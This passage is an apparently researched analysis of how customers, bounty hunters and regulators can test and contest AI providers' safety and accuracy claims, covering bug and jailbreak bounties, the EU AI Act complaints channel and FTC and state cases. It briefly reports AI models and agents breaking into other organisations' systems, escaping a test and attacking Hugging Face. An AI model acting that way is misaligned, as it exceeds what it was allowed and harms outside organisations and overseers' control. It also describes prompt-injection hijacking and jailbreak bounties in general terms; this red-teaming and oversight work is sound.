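A hospital can improve its chances of persuading a consumer organisation to run a test by finding a version of its question that ordinary people would ask. Few subscribers care how well a model answers pharmacists, but many parents might ask a chatbot how much painkiller to give a feverish child. The hospital could give the organisation some typical questions and the evidence that made the hospital suspicious. The organisation should still choose the final questions and grade the answers itself, or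 the provider could dismiss the test as just a customer's complaint.

Any challenger's test can go out of date when the model changes, but consumer organisations have some experience with this problem. Stiftung Warentest tests many electronic products continuously because they are on sale only briefly, and it adds the results to its online databases soon afterwards. It could do the same with chatbots. The Which? article, by contrast, came out two months after the testing.

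### Why readers who never pay may not matter

Which? had about 500,000 members in June 2025 and nearly 18 million users across its website and social media, so roughly one in 36 paid. Its work also appeared in almost 40,000 news articles that year. A larger share of the 40 hospitals, at least seven, would have to split the cost of the dosing test for each payer to come out ahead.

An extra reader costs the tester almost nothing. Free coverage also advertises the subscription and makes a bad result more damaging to the provider. OpenAI has little reason to worry about a finding that only Which? members can see. These reasons may explain why Which? published its test of AI tools, including ChatGPT, free of charge, even though subscribers, some of whom joined for advice on products such as washing machines, had paid for most of the organisation's work.

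Free-riding becomes a problem if members leave because they can get the same detail elsewhere. Which? and Consumer Reports each lost 4% to 5% of their members in a year, though CHOICE gained some. Which? links its lower subscription income to changing consumer behaviour, and reports that more people now use AI to find reviews and guidance. A chatbot that summarises a product test gives its user a reason not to subscribe to the organisation that ran the test. The summary may also be wrong. When Which? asked Copilot a question about travel, the answer listed Which? as a source but did not follow its advice.

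## Paying outsiders for each flaw they find

A bug bounty is a provider's standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws that meet published rules. A consumer organisation pays for a test before it knows whether there is anything to find, whereas the provider pays only after someone has found a flaw. Software companies have long used bounties to find security holes, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now offer them for some flaws in their AI products. Users can benefit from the repairs without contributing, because the provider funds the bounty. But the provider also decides which flaws count, even though its own safety claim is in doubt.

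### From report to repair

A company first publishes the bounty's scope, which lists the products covered and the kinds of flaw it will pay for. Suppose someone finds that an AI assistant can leak a user's private files. The finder, known as a bug hunter, checks that such leaks are in scope and submits a report, often through a platform such as Bugcrowd or HackerOne. The report has to explain the flaw well enough for a stranger to reproduce it.

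Staff then triage the report by trying to reproduce the flaw, checking whether anyone has reported it before and judging how serious it is. If they accept the report, the company pays the hunter and its engineers repair the flaw. Finally, the hunter or the company discloses the flaw to the public. A company can skip disclosure, which leaves any false safety claim uncorrected.

A hospital that reports a flaw pays only for the time it takes to write the report. The provider pays the reward and the cost of triaging all reports, including worthless ones. In October 2026, Google suspended the bounty for its open-source software until 2027. It explained that automated submissions had risen sharply, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). The software project cURL had already ended its cash rewards in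 January, according to Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*.

Google's separate bounty for AI products stayed open, but any provider can close or narrow a bounty when it likes, or never offer one. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, compared seven AI companies and found that DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI had no bounty for flaws in their models.

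### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

When OpenAI opened its first bounty in 2023, it paid for security flaws and asked people to report problems with the model's safety through a separate form, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. On March 25, 2026, OpenAI launched a public bounty for safety problems.

The new programme mostly concerns agents, AI products that act on a user's behalf. OpenAI (2026) pays for reports of flaws that let an attacker's text take over someone's agent, and of other cases where an agent could plausibly cause material harm. It also pays for reports of flaws that leak its confidential information or let people get round its account controls, such as bans. Fixing these last two kinds of flaw protects OpenAI at least as much as its users.

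Jailbreaks are out of scope. Other flaws may qualify for a reward case by case if they lead directly to user harm and the hunter can propose "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A wrong dose can harm someone, but nobody can offer a discrete repair for a model that gets 2% of doses wrong, so the hospital would probably earn nothing by reporting the error.

The maximum reward at launch was $7,500. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* says this was for serious, consistently reproducible flaws with clear recommended fixes, and that OpenAI had the final say on every payment. Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* reports that the programme's page showed two rewards, averaging $500, a few days after the launch. By June 2026 the page showed six rewards and an average of $250, the minimum, over the previous three months. If the first two rewards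 averaged $500 and the other four $250, OpenAI had paid about $2,000 in total, a hundredth of the cost of the dosing test.

OpenAI's security bounty is much bigger. It had made 417 awards by the end of March, with a recent average of about $591. In November 2026 OpenAI raised its security rewards to as much as $30,000 for critical flaws in its main products. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that an exceptional finding can earn $100,000, or up to $172,000 with bonuses. The higher figure is about 23 times the maximum SecurityWeek reported for safety flaws.

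### What Anthropic and Google pay for

Anthropic and Google have made nearly opposite choices about jailbreaks. Anthropic's safety bounty pays for nothing else, while Google excludes them.

| Programme | What it mainly pays for | Top reward | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Harmful or hijacked agents; leaks of OpenAI's information; ways round account controls | $7,500 | The public |
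| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge | $50,000 | Accepted applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal jailbreaks that extract harmful biological information | $35,000 | Accepted applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement |
| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Attacks that alter a victim's account or data, leak private information or steal a model | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | The public |

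Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, participants try to get past the filters that guard its latest model. Anthropic gives them free access, so they don't have to pay for queries or worry that testing breaks the rules. It pays more when the harmful answers they obtain are more detailed and accurate, which it judges by its "sole criteria and discretion". Participants may say that they took part, but they may not reveal any jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Secrecy makes sense while a dangerous jailbreak still works, but after that it mainly lets Anthropic decide whether the public hears about it.

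OpenAI's bounty for biological risks is similar. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made it permanent and doubled the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000.

Google told bug hunters that a bounty was not "the right format for addressing content-related issues" and asked them to report such problems through the products themselves. Its AI bug bounty offers rewards of up to $20,000, or up to $30,000 with bonuses (McDade, 2025, *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*). SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in AI products by October 2025. Most of that money probably went to people Google had invited, since a single invitation-only event in Tokyo in April 2025 produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

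### Why OpenAI has paid so little

The June figures come from *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. The post criticises OpenAI for making few awards, paying little for them and not publishing which reports it rejected or why. It dates the programme's start to July 2025, eight months before the public launch. If that is right, six awards is few for almost a year, although fewer people could have known about the programme before March.

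The author also objects to OpenAI's rule that an attack must work at least half the time. Text that takes over an agent on one attempt in ten would fail this rule, but an attacker who tried it on 1,000 people could expect to succeed against about 100. This objection is strong, though the rule may be narrower than the post implies. OpenAI's announcement applies it only to attacks that hijack an agent through someone else's text. The author also quotes another rule that accepts less reliable attacks if the result is serious enough and the hunter can show that it was not a fluke.

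The author thinks the most likely explanation for the low payments is that OpenAI's systems are already mostly robust. It is also possible that too few people know about the programme, or that OpenAI interprets its rules narrowly to save money. Saving on rewards seems the least convincing motive, because six maximum awards would have cost only $45,000. A company might still write narrow rules to limit the time its engineers spend triaging reports.

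Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing how many reports OpenAI received. Six awards from ten reports would suggest that hardly anyone was looking, while six from 2,000 would suggest either robust products or very strict judges. The post recommends publishing examples of accepted and rejected reports, with dangerous details removed. This would take OpenAI little effort and save hunters from working on flaws it won't pay for.

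### What a hunter can expect to earn

A hunter's expected pay is the chance of a reward multiplied by its size, divided by the hours of work. With a 5% chance of OpenAI's $7,500 maximum for 40 hours' work, it comes to:

**0.05 × $7,500 ÷ 40 ≈ $9 an hour**

At June's average reward of $250, the same hunter could expect to earn about 31 cents an hour. A specialist who normally charges $200 an hour would earn more from ordinary work even if the $7,500 were certain, because 40 hours of that work would bring in $8,000.

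The 5% is an assumption, and we have little data to check it against. In the first year of Google's AI bounty, hunters submitted more than 140 reports, and about one in six led to a fix, according to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. That rate is well above 5%, but it leaves out everyone who searched and found nothing to report. Google paid just over $50,000 that year, or roughly $360 per report.

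Ordinary security bounties often pay badly too. In 2025, the security company Sophos paid $59,400 for about 52 reports through its bounty, which had about 420 participants. That works out to about $14 an hour if participants worked an average of ten hours each, or about $3.50 if they averaged 40. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues surveyed 159 bounty hunters for *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (2023). Of these, 33 made less than $1,000 a year from bounties and another 57 made less than $30,000.

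A few people earn a lot from bounties. In 2025 Google paid $17.1 million to 747 researchers across all its bounties, according to the German technology site heise online. The average was about $22,900 each, but this excludes people who found nothing and doesn't show how unequal the payments were. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) describes research on earlier bounties in which a small group found the most valuable flaws. The top 1% of hunters sold to nearly five programmes each.

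Bug hunters have a financial reason to move between programmes. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (2016) found that the total reward from finding k flaws in one programme grew roughly as k^1.40, but the chance of finding that many fell as k^−1.85. Multiplying the two gives an expected payoff that falls as k^−0.45, so at the tenth flaw it is about 35% of what it was at the first. To keep hunters looking, a programme has to raise its rewards or give them something new to search.

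OpenAI's safety bounty competes with security and jailbreak bounties for the same people. A 5% chance of the $30,000 OpenAI now offers for a critical security flaw is worth $37.50 an hour, four times as much as the same chance of $7,500. By the same calculation, the jailbreak bounties pay even more, about $44 an hour for Anthropic's and $62.50 for OpenAI's, but a universal jailbreak is presumably much harder to find. The jailbreak bounties also offer less public credit, which mattered to many of the volunteers in Bergstrom and colleagues' experiment.

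### One report for every provider

A flaw in one company's model often affects its competitors' models too. Someone who wants all of them to fix it has to find and fill in the right form for each company. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that the forms ranged from seven fields for OpenAI's bounty to 53 for a system run by MITRE, an American research organisation. Only three of the 12 let people report anonymously.

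Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share flaw reports with competitors. A company that did so would let its rivals benefit for free from reports it had paid for.

FLARE-AI, the system that Longpre and colleagues built, lets the person who found a flaw choose which developers, government agencies and public databases receive the report. That person fills in one form, which has six required fields and up to 30 in all. The system turns the answers into a standard report that other organisations' software can read, sends it to the chosen recipients and keeps no copy. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), an earlier paper led by Longpre, had called for standard reports and a shared way of distributing them.

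FLARE-AI accepts reports of every kind of flaw, including those that bounties exclude, so a pharmacist could use it to report wrong doses. If the report went to a public database, the other 39 hospitals might read about them too. However, FLARE-AI pays nothing and can't make a provider respond. Several organisations have promised to connect their systems to it, but Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. Sending details of an unrepaired flaw to many recipients also gives attackers more chances to obtain them.

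A hunter who finds a jailbreak through Anthropic's private bounty programme needs Anthropic's permission to tell OpenAI about it, even if the same method works on OpenAI's model. Providers could instead agree to share reports and each pay for the flaws that affect them. If five providers had the same flaw and each paid $7,500, the hunter's expected pay would rise from $9 to about $47 an hour.

### When a flaw also refutes a claim

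Most bounty reports describe a flaw without contradicting anything the provider has said. A model that is "fewer than 1% wrong" on dosing questions can still be wrong about any particular dose. Similarly, one success with the technique Amazon reported would be consistent with Anthropic's statement that its new filter stops the technique "in over 99% of cases", quoted in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). If the technique really worked 2% of the time, a bounty hunter would need about as many attempts to refute that figure as there are answers in the dosing test.

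A single finding can refute a claim that something never happens or that nobody can do it. A bounty can test such a claim only if it defines failure the same way the claim does. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) came close. It offered $25,000 for one prompt that would make GPT-5 answer ten biological and chemical safety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI set this condition before testing began, so a winner would have disproved any claim that GPT-5's safeguards could withstand such a prompt. The public would also need to hear about the win, which a confidentiality agreement can prevent.

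A bounty on an unreleased safeguard is less useful for contesting claims, because there may be no public claim about the safeguard to correct. In 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of a filter it had not yet launched (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). Finding a flaw at that stage is better for users, who never face it.

Providers also cite unsuccessful bounties as evidence of safety. Anthropic did this with Fable 5, which went 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak. That is equivalent to about 25 attempts of 40 hours each. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, all 25 would still fail 28% of the time. The record is therefore compatible with a safeguard that a determined group could break within a few months. Customers should ask how many people took part and what they found short of a universal jailbreak.

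### Bounties that somebody else pays for

Users, governments or foundations could write the scope themselves if they paid for the bounty. The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws in software that much of the internet depends on, is a precedent. *Understanding the Heterogeneity of Contributors in Bug Bounty Programs* (2017) lists its sponsors as Facebook, Microsoft and HackerOne. Facebook and Microsoft had enough at stake to pay even though everyone else would benefit.

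Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, runs 0DIN, a bounty programme for flaws in generative AI. Longpre and colleagues list it among the systems that accept reports about any company's products. Such a bounty can cover flaws that the provider would rather exclude, but Mozilla cannot give bounty hunters a safe harbour for testing another company's model.

A prize can also make it worthwhile for one hospital to pay for a challenge alone. Suppose the provider claims that its assistant never shows one patient's records to another patient, so that a single example would refute it. A hospital that would save $150,000 by learning that the claim was false could offer a $50,000 prize. If somebody won, the hospital would come out $100,000 ahead, and if nobody did, it would keep its money. It would have reason to offer the prize even if the other 39 hospitals benefited without contributing.

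The hospital would still have to pay for checking the reports. If 500 people each sent one in and a specialist charging $200 an hour spent half an hour on each, this would cost $50,000 whether or not anyone won. Requiring a deposit from each hunter, returned for any serious report, would discourage some worthless reports, but it would also deter honest hunters with little money.

A prize works badly for the dosing claim itself. A hunter would have to run the whole test, which costs $200,000. With a one-in-five chance of refuting the claim, the hunter would need a prize of about $1 million to break even. Few hunters could risk $200,000, and if several ran the test, all but one might lose their money. The hospitals would do better to pay for the test directly.

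Governments could afford prizes much more easily than a hospital could. A $50,000 prize would take less than a thousandth of the UK AI Security Institute's yearly budget. The institute could also require that every valid report go to the provider and a regulator at the same time, with a set publication date. Foundations could pay for similar prizes, and *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* suggests offering them to people who show that a hypothetical danger is real, such as a model copying itself without human help in a controlled setting. Such a demonstration would inform the whole field, but it would challenge a particular provider's claim only if that provider had denied that its model could do this.

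The same post raises the idea of large rewards for revealing serious risks that an AI company is keeping private. These rewards could help test claims about a company's internal practices, such as the one the Midas Project disputed, which hunters with ordinary accounts can't check. But an employee who came forward might lose a well-paid job and face a lawsuit over confidential information. A foundation could offer compensation, but it could not protect the employee from a lawsuit or order the company to hand over its records.

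## Taking the evidence to a regulator

A regulator can often order an AI company to open its records, which a foundation cannot do, and taxpayers pay most of the cost of the investigation. The complainant still has to pay for the initial evidence that persuades officials to investigate.

### What the complainant still pays for

A regulator needs only a good reason for suspicion, which costs less to establish than proof. Instead of buying the full $200,000 dosing test, a hospital could grade 200 answers at $100 each and complain if it found five or more mistakes. A model with a true error rate of 1% would make that many about 5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 2% about 37% of the time. This $20,000 test would therefore miss most cases where a provider claimed 1% and the true rate was 2%.

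Suppose, as before, that there is a one-in-five chance that the claim is false and that a hospital would save $150,000 by finding out. Even if the regulator investigated every complaint and always reached the right answer, each hospital's average gain would be:

**0.2 × 0.37 × $150,000 ≈ $11,000**

One hospital would lose money by paying for the small test alone, but two could split the cost and come out slightly ahead. The full test would take seven hospitals to break even or better. These gains depend on how likely the regulator is to act on a complaint. If it took up only one in five, the average gain would fall to about $2,200, and it would take nine hospitals to cover the cost.

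### The EU's channel for companies that build on a model

The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has sole authority to enforce those duties, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. On July 31, the Commission published a complaints channel for downstream providers, who have a right to complain under Article 89(2).

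The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) limits the channel to complaints about Articles 53 to 55 of the EU AI Act. These articles require a provider to document its model, give certain information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also test them, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

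The articles contain no general duty to advertise truthfully, so a software firm that sells a dosing assistant could not complain merely because the provider's advertised claim of "fewer than 1% wrong" was false. But Article 53 requires the provider to give such firms documentation that explains what the model can and cannot do. If that documentation repeated the 1% figure, or left out a weakness on children's doses that the provider knew about, the firm would have grounds to complain.

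*Article 89*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the complaint to name a point of contact at the provider, describe the facts, identify the rules the provider has allegedly broken and explain why the firm thinks so. The Commission also wants the firm to explain why it counts as a downstream provider, and encourages it to attach evidence. The dosing firm could send the provider's documentation, its own 200 questions and the answers, the model version and the test dates. It has to sign the form and email it, and can write in any official EU language.

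A hospital that buys a finished dosing assistant cannot use this channel, even though its pharmacists may have the best evidence. The Commission offers two other tools, but neither is an adequate substitute.

| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream provider complaint | Companies that build an AI system on a model | The model provider's duties under Articles 53 to 55 | No |
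| General complaint tool | Any person or organisation | AI systems that the AI Office supervises, but not duties under Articles 53 to 55 | No |
| Whistleblower tool | Eligible people who work with AI providers or deployers | Possible violations of the Act | Yes |

The AI Office supervises systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms. A hospital whose staff use ChatGPT could therefore report a breach involving ChatGPT as a product. However, the European Commission tells people not to use the general tool for complaints about model providers' duties.

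National authorities handle most other AI systems, and many were slow to get ready. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point, according to a European Parliament briefing reported in 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include accuracy requirements, will not apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

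A hospital that built its own assistant might qualify for the downstream channel. The Act's definition of a provider includes an organisation that has an AI system developed and puts it into service under its own name, even free of charge. But a hospital that claimed this status would also take on a provider's legal duties, so it should talk to a lawyer first. Most hospitals would do better to give their evidence to the firm that sold them the assistant and ask it to complain.

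### Signing a complaint against your own supplier

That firm then has to put its name on a complaint against a company it depends on. The Commission asks for identification and contact details so it can assess the complaint properly, and it promises confidentiality. But a provider facing a fine has a right to see the evidence against it.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. Once the Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings, the provider can ask for every document they mention, with business secrets and other confidential information redacted. Its outside lawyers and experts can normally read the whole file without redactions, but are not allowed to share what they see. The provider has no right to the file before it receives the preliminary findings, so if the Commission drops the matter before then, this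 procedure should not reveal who complained.

A complainant could ask the Commission to keep its name confidential. The regulation does not expressly guarantee confidentiality, and a description of the complainant's product might reveal who it is anyway. PPC Land, an online marketing news site, reports that the Commission keeps personal data from complaints for 10 years after closing a file. The site describes complaining about a supplier as "a commercial decision as much as a legal one".

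Suppose losing the model would cost the firm $500,000 in rebuilding work and lost sales. Even a 5% chance of that is an expected loss of $25,000, more than the small dosing test costs. A provider could also punish the firm less obviously, such as by withdrawing a discount or refusing it early access to the next model. Because Anthropic can end a business agreement without giving a reason, a customer might never be able to prove retaliation. No provider is publicly known to have punished a customer for using the EU channel, but the risk alone may keep a firm from reporting.

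A firm has less to fear if it is already moving to another supplier, or if it builds on several models and can switch more easily. Firms could also complain at the same time, since losing ten customers at once would be expensive for a provider.

A firm might even be able to complain about a provider it doesn't use. For example, a firm that builds only on Google's model might be able to complain about OpenAI. Article 89 gives "downstream providers" the right to complain and does not clearly limit it to complaints about their own suppliers. But the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes complaints about the providers of the models that firms build on, so the Commission may read the right more narrowly.

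The complainant gets very little in return for these risks. It receives no share of any fine, and the regulation sets no deadline for the Commission to decide whether to open formal proceedings. If the Commission opens them because of a complaint and later wants to close them without a fine, it must first hear the complainant's views.

No complaint made through the channel seems to be public yet. The Commission handles complaints confidentially, so some may exist, but other firms can't learn from them how much evidence is enough or whether their suppliers would find out about a complaint.

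### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of the most advanced models received extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler's firm, which represents AI providers in dealings with the Office, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

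Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules, and asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety. Many of the requests therefore concerned copyright, so the total is a poor measure of safety enforcement. The safety questions covered how developers prevented people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model after release.

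These questions would be useful to anyone contesting a claim about a provider's safety practices. A provider can ignore a customer who asks how it responded to an outside tester's warning, but if it ignores the AI Office, the Commission can send a further request and then fine it. The Act also allows fines for incorrect or misleading answers, so a provider that repeats a vague public assurance in its answer can be fined if the assurance is false.

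The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the EU's requests for information as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation, so receiving one does not mean a company has been accused of wrongdoing.

In October Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their models broke into other organisations' systems during testing. According to the report, as relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission has not publicly named either company as a recipient.

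The two cases also raise the question of whether the Act covers a model still being tested. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Commission considers that the duties on advanced models begin with the main training run and last until the model is retired. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, quotes a legal researcher, Gianmarco Gori, who sees no clear consensus on the question. The answer also affects complaints, because the downstream channel covers only providers that have placed their models on the EU market.

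Soares also reports that the Commission has acknowledged a missing incident report. The Act required OpenAI to submit one after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software, but OpenAI did not. The Commission's acknowledgment is closer to a finding than anything in the requests, but no fine has been made public.

If the AI Office opens a full evaluation, it can get much more access than any hired auditor. The Commission can demand the model's source code and its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. It can ask for the same access as the provider's own employees, and can order the provider to switch off logging that would show what the evaluators are doing. Providers can usually watch invited testers work, a serious problem that such an order avoids. The Commission can have outside experts carry out the evaluation, but must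 consider any contracts they had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months.

The AI Office needs staff to use these powers. Before they took effect, it had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary answer reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). In July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a lower figure of 36 for the evaluation unit. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together, or roughly two for each company that received a request, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. Reading complaints would add to their work.

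Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. More money alone may not solve the staffing problem. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that at least two AI Office staff had left for Britain's AI Security Institute, which started with more than twice the AI Office's budget and fewer bureaucratic rules.

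The AI Office has so few staff that it would be sensible to deal with a model that breaks into other companies' systems before one that gets 2% of doses wrong. The software firm is therefore unlikely to get an early answer.

### The American rule that advertisers need evidence

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Office's complaints channel, but it has an older rule better suited to false accuracy figures. The Federal Trade Commission's advertising policy requires a company to have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before making it. If an advertisement says that tests prove something, the company must have tests that prove it. How much evidence is reasonable depends partly on the product, the harm a false claim could do and the cost of testing.

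Going to a regulator changes who has to pay for the main test. A hospital that wants to refute a provider's claim of "fewer than 1% wrong" has to show that the true error rate is higher. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can instead ask the provider for the evidence it had when it published the figure. If it had none, the advertisement was deceptive, even if the figure later turns out to be correct. Anyone can report a provider to the FTC, including a deployer that builds nothing, but only the agency can enforce the FTC Act.

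The FTC applied the rule to Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's 2025 complaint, independent testing found the tool to be only 53% accurate on general-purpose writing. Workado had also said that it developed the tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model was suited only to academic writing.

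Workado settled, and the FTC made its order final in August 2025. The company may not advertise its products' accuracy without competent and reliable evidence. It also had to tell customers about the settlement and report on its compliance. The order imposed no fine, though later violations could cost more than $50,000 each. Because the case settled, no court ruled on whether the allegations were true.

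A customer could have shown at very little cost that something was wrong, by testing the detector on 20 texts. A detector with 98% accuracy would make three or more mistakes less than 1% of the time, whereas one with 53% accuracy would make about nine mistakes on average. The FTC also had the power to stop the advertisement.

Officials contribute more when nobody else can afford to test a provider's claim. Pieces Technologies sold Texas hospitals an AI tool that summarises patients' conditions for medical staff, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. If the true rate were ten times higher, a hospital would need to grade about 30,000 summaries to have an 80% chance of exposing the difference. At $100 to grade each summary, that would cost about $3 million.

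The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated under the state's consumer protection law and announced a settlement in September 2024. Paxton alleged that the figures were likely inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and paid no penalty. If it advertises such figures again, it must explain what they mean and how it calculated them, or have an independent auditor substantiate them. Pieces could choose and pay the auditor itself, an arrangement that failed badly in Gujarat.

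Texas did not publish a measured hallucination rate, so its hospitals still don't know how often the tool made severe mistakes. The settlement did help them, because they can now see how the company calculates any new figure. But it helped them much less than the Michigan study helped Epic's customers, who got a measurement to compare with the advertised one.

### California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk

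Neither of those cases involved a leading model or a claim about catastrophic risk. The Midas Project based its complaint against OpenAI on SB 53, a California law written for such claims. The law forbids developers of the most advanced models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risks of their models or how they manage those risks. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

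SB 53 sets much the same threshold for catastrophic risk as the FRONTIER Act, so it does not cover the dosing claim. It would cover Anthropic's statement that a model's risk was "low rather than very low". But SB 53 exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and a company that honestly misjudged the evidence could probably rely on this exemption.

OpenAI, which has called its framework ambiguous, might try the same defence against the Midas Project. The attorney general would have to show that OpenAI's public statements were misleading, and perhaps also that its reading of the framework was unreasonable. Unlike the Midas Project, the attorney general can subpoena internal messages about how staff understood the rule, which could settle the question.

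Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53 for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. By July 2026, the Midas Project's complaint had led to no public enforcement action. A watchdog in this position cannot tell whether officials have rejected its complaint or are still working on it, and it cannot bring its own suit under SB 53.

An older complaint to the FTC had a similar outcome. In March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a Washington research group, asked the agency to investigate OpenAI over GPT-4. That July the *Washington Post* reported that the FTC had sent OpenAI a long demand for records, including information about false statements its models made about people. More than two years passed without a public finding. The complaint may have helped start an investigation, but GPT-4's users learned nothing from it while they were still deciding whether to rely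 on the model.

### California's lawsuit and the FTC's inquiries

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the attack on Hugging Face. The central allegation, according to the *Los Angeles Times*, is that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents broke into Hugging Face, but the court would still have to decide whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack and whether its safeguards were legally inadequate.

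California had much more to start from than the Midas Project did, because OpenAI had published its own account of the attack and outside researchers had investigated it. Those researchers could not make OpenAI hand over documents it wanted to withhold. In a lawsuit, California can ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce them, and can question its staff under oath. If the court lets the public see the documents and testimony, customers may learn more from them than from the verdict.

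The FTC is at an earlier stage with both OpenAI and Anthropic. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

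| Case | What officials have alleged | What they have established |
|---|---|---|
| FTC and Workado | A 98% accuracy claim when tests found 53% | A binding order, but no court ruling on the facts |
| Texas and Pieces Technologies | A hallucination rate that was likely inaccurate | A settlement, with no measured rate published |
| California and OpenAI | Inadequate safeguards that foreseeably led to the Hugging Face attack | No ruling yet |
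| FTC inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic | No public charges yet | Nothing yet |

A deployer should be careful about citing any of these to its supplier. A subpoena shows that officials want information, and a company that has done nothing wrong can receive one. The Workado order is the strongest precedent for the dosing claim because it concerns a specific accuracy figure.

### Whether the powers are worth the wait

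A provider may take enforcement seriously even if it is rare. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the EU can fine a model provider up to 3% of its global annual turnover, which is $600 million for a provider with $20 billion in turnover. Even a 1% chance of the maximum fine would be an expected cost of $6 million, 30 times the price of the dosing test. The threat could make a provider check its documentation before publishing it, which would help every downstream user, including those who never complain.

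That calculation depends on officials being willing to impose the fine. Their willingness changes with politics, so they might well take up a complaint they would have ignored a year earlier. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled a year-old order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Citing the Trump administration's AI policy, it said the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation. Less than a year later, after models had broken into real companies, the FTC was sending subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic.

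European officials face political pressure as well. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told Soares that the AI Office needs political backing, resources and technical expertise to act immediately. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out that a provider threatened with a ban can answer that it has fixed the problem or replaced the model. By then, the regulator may have spent months on a product that no longer exists.

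The EU's procedure gives a provider at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, and the investigation before that could easily last longer than a model like GPT‑5.5 Instant stays in use. The Commission can order urgent measures, including keeping a model off the market, when there is a risk of serious damage to health or safety. A hospital with evidence of dangerous dosing errors could ask its software supplier to stress that risk in a complaint, but it should change its own procedures immediately.

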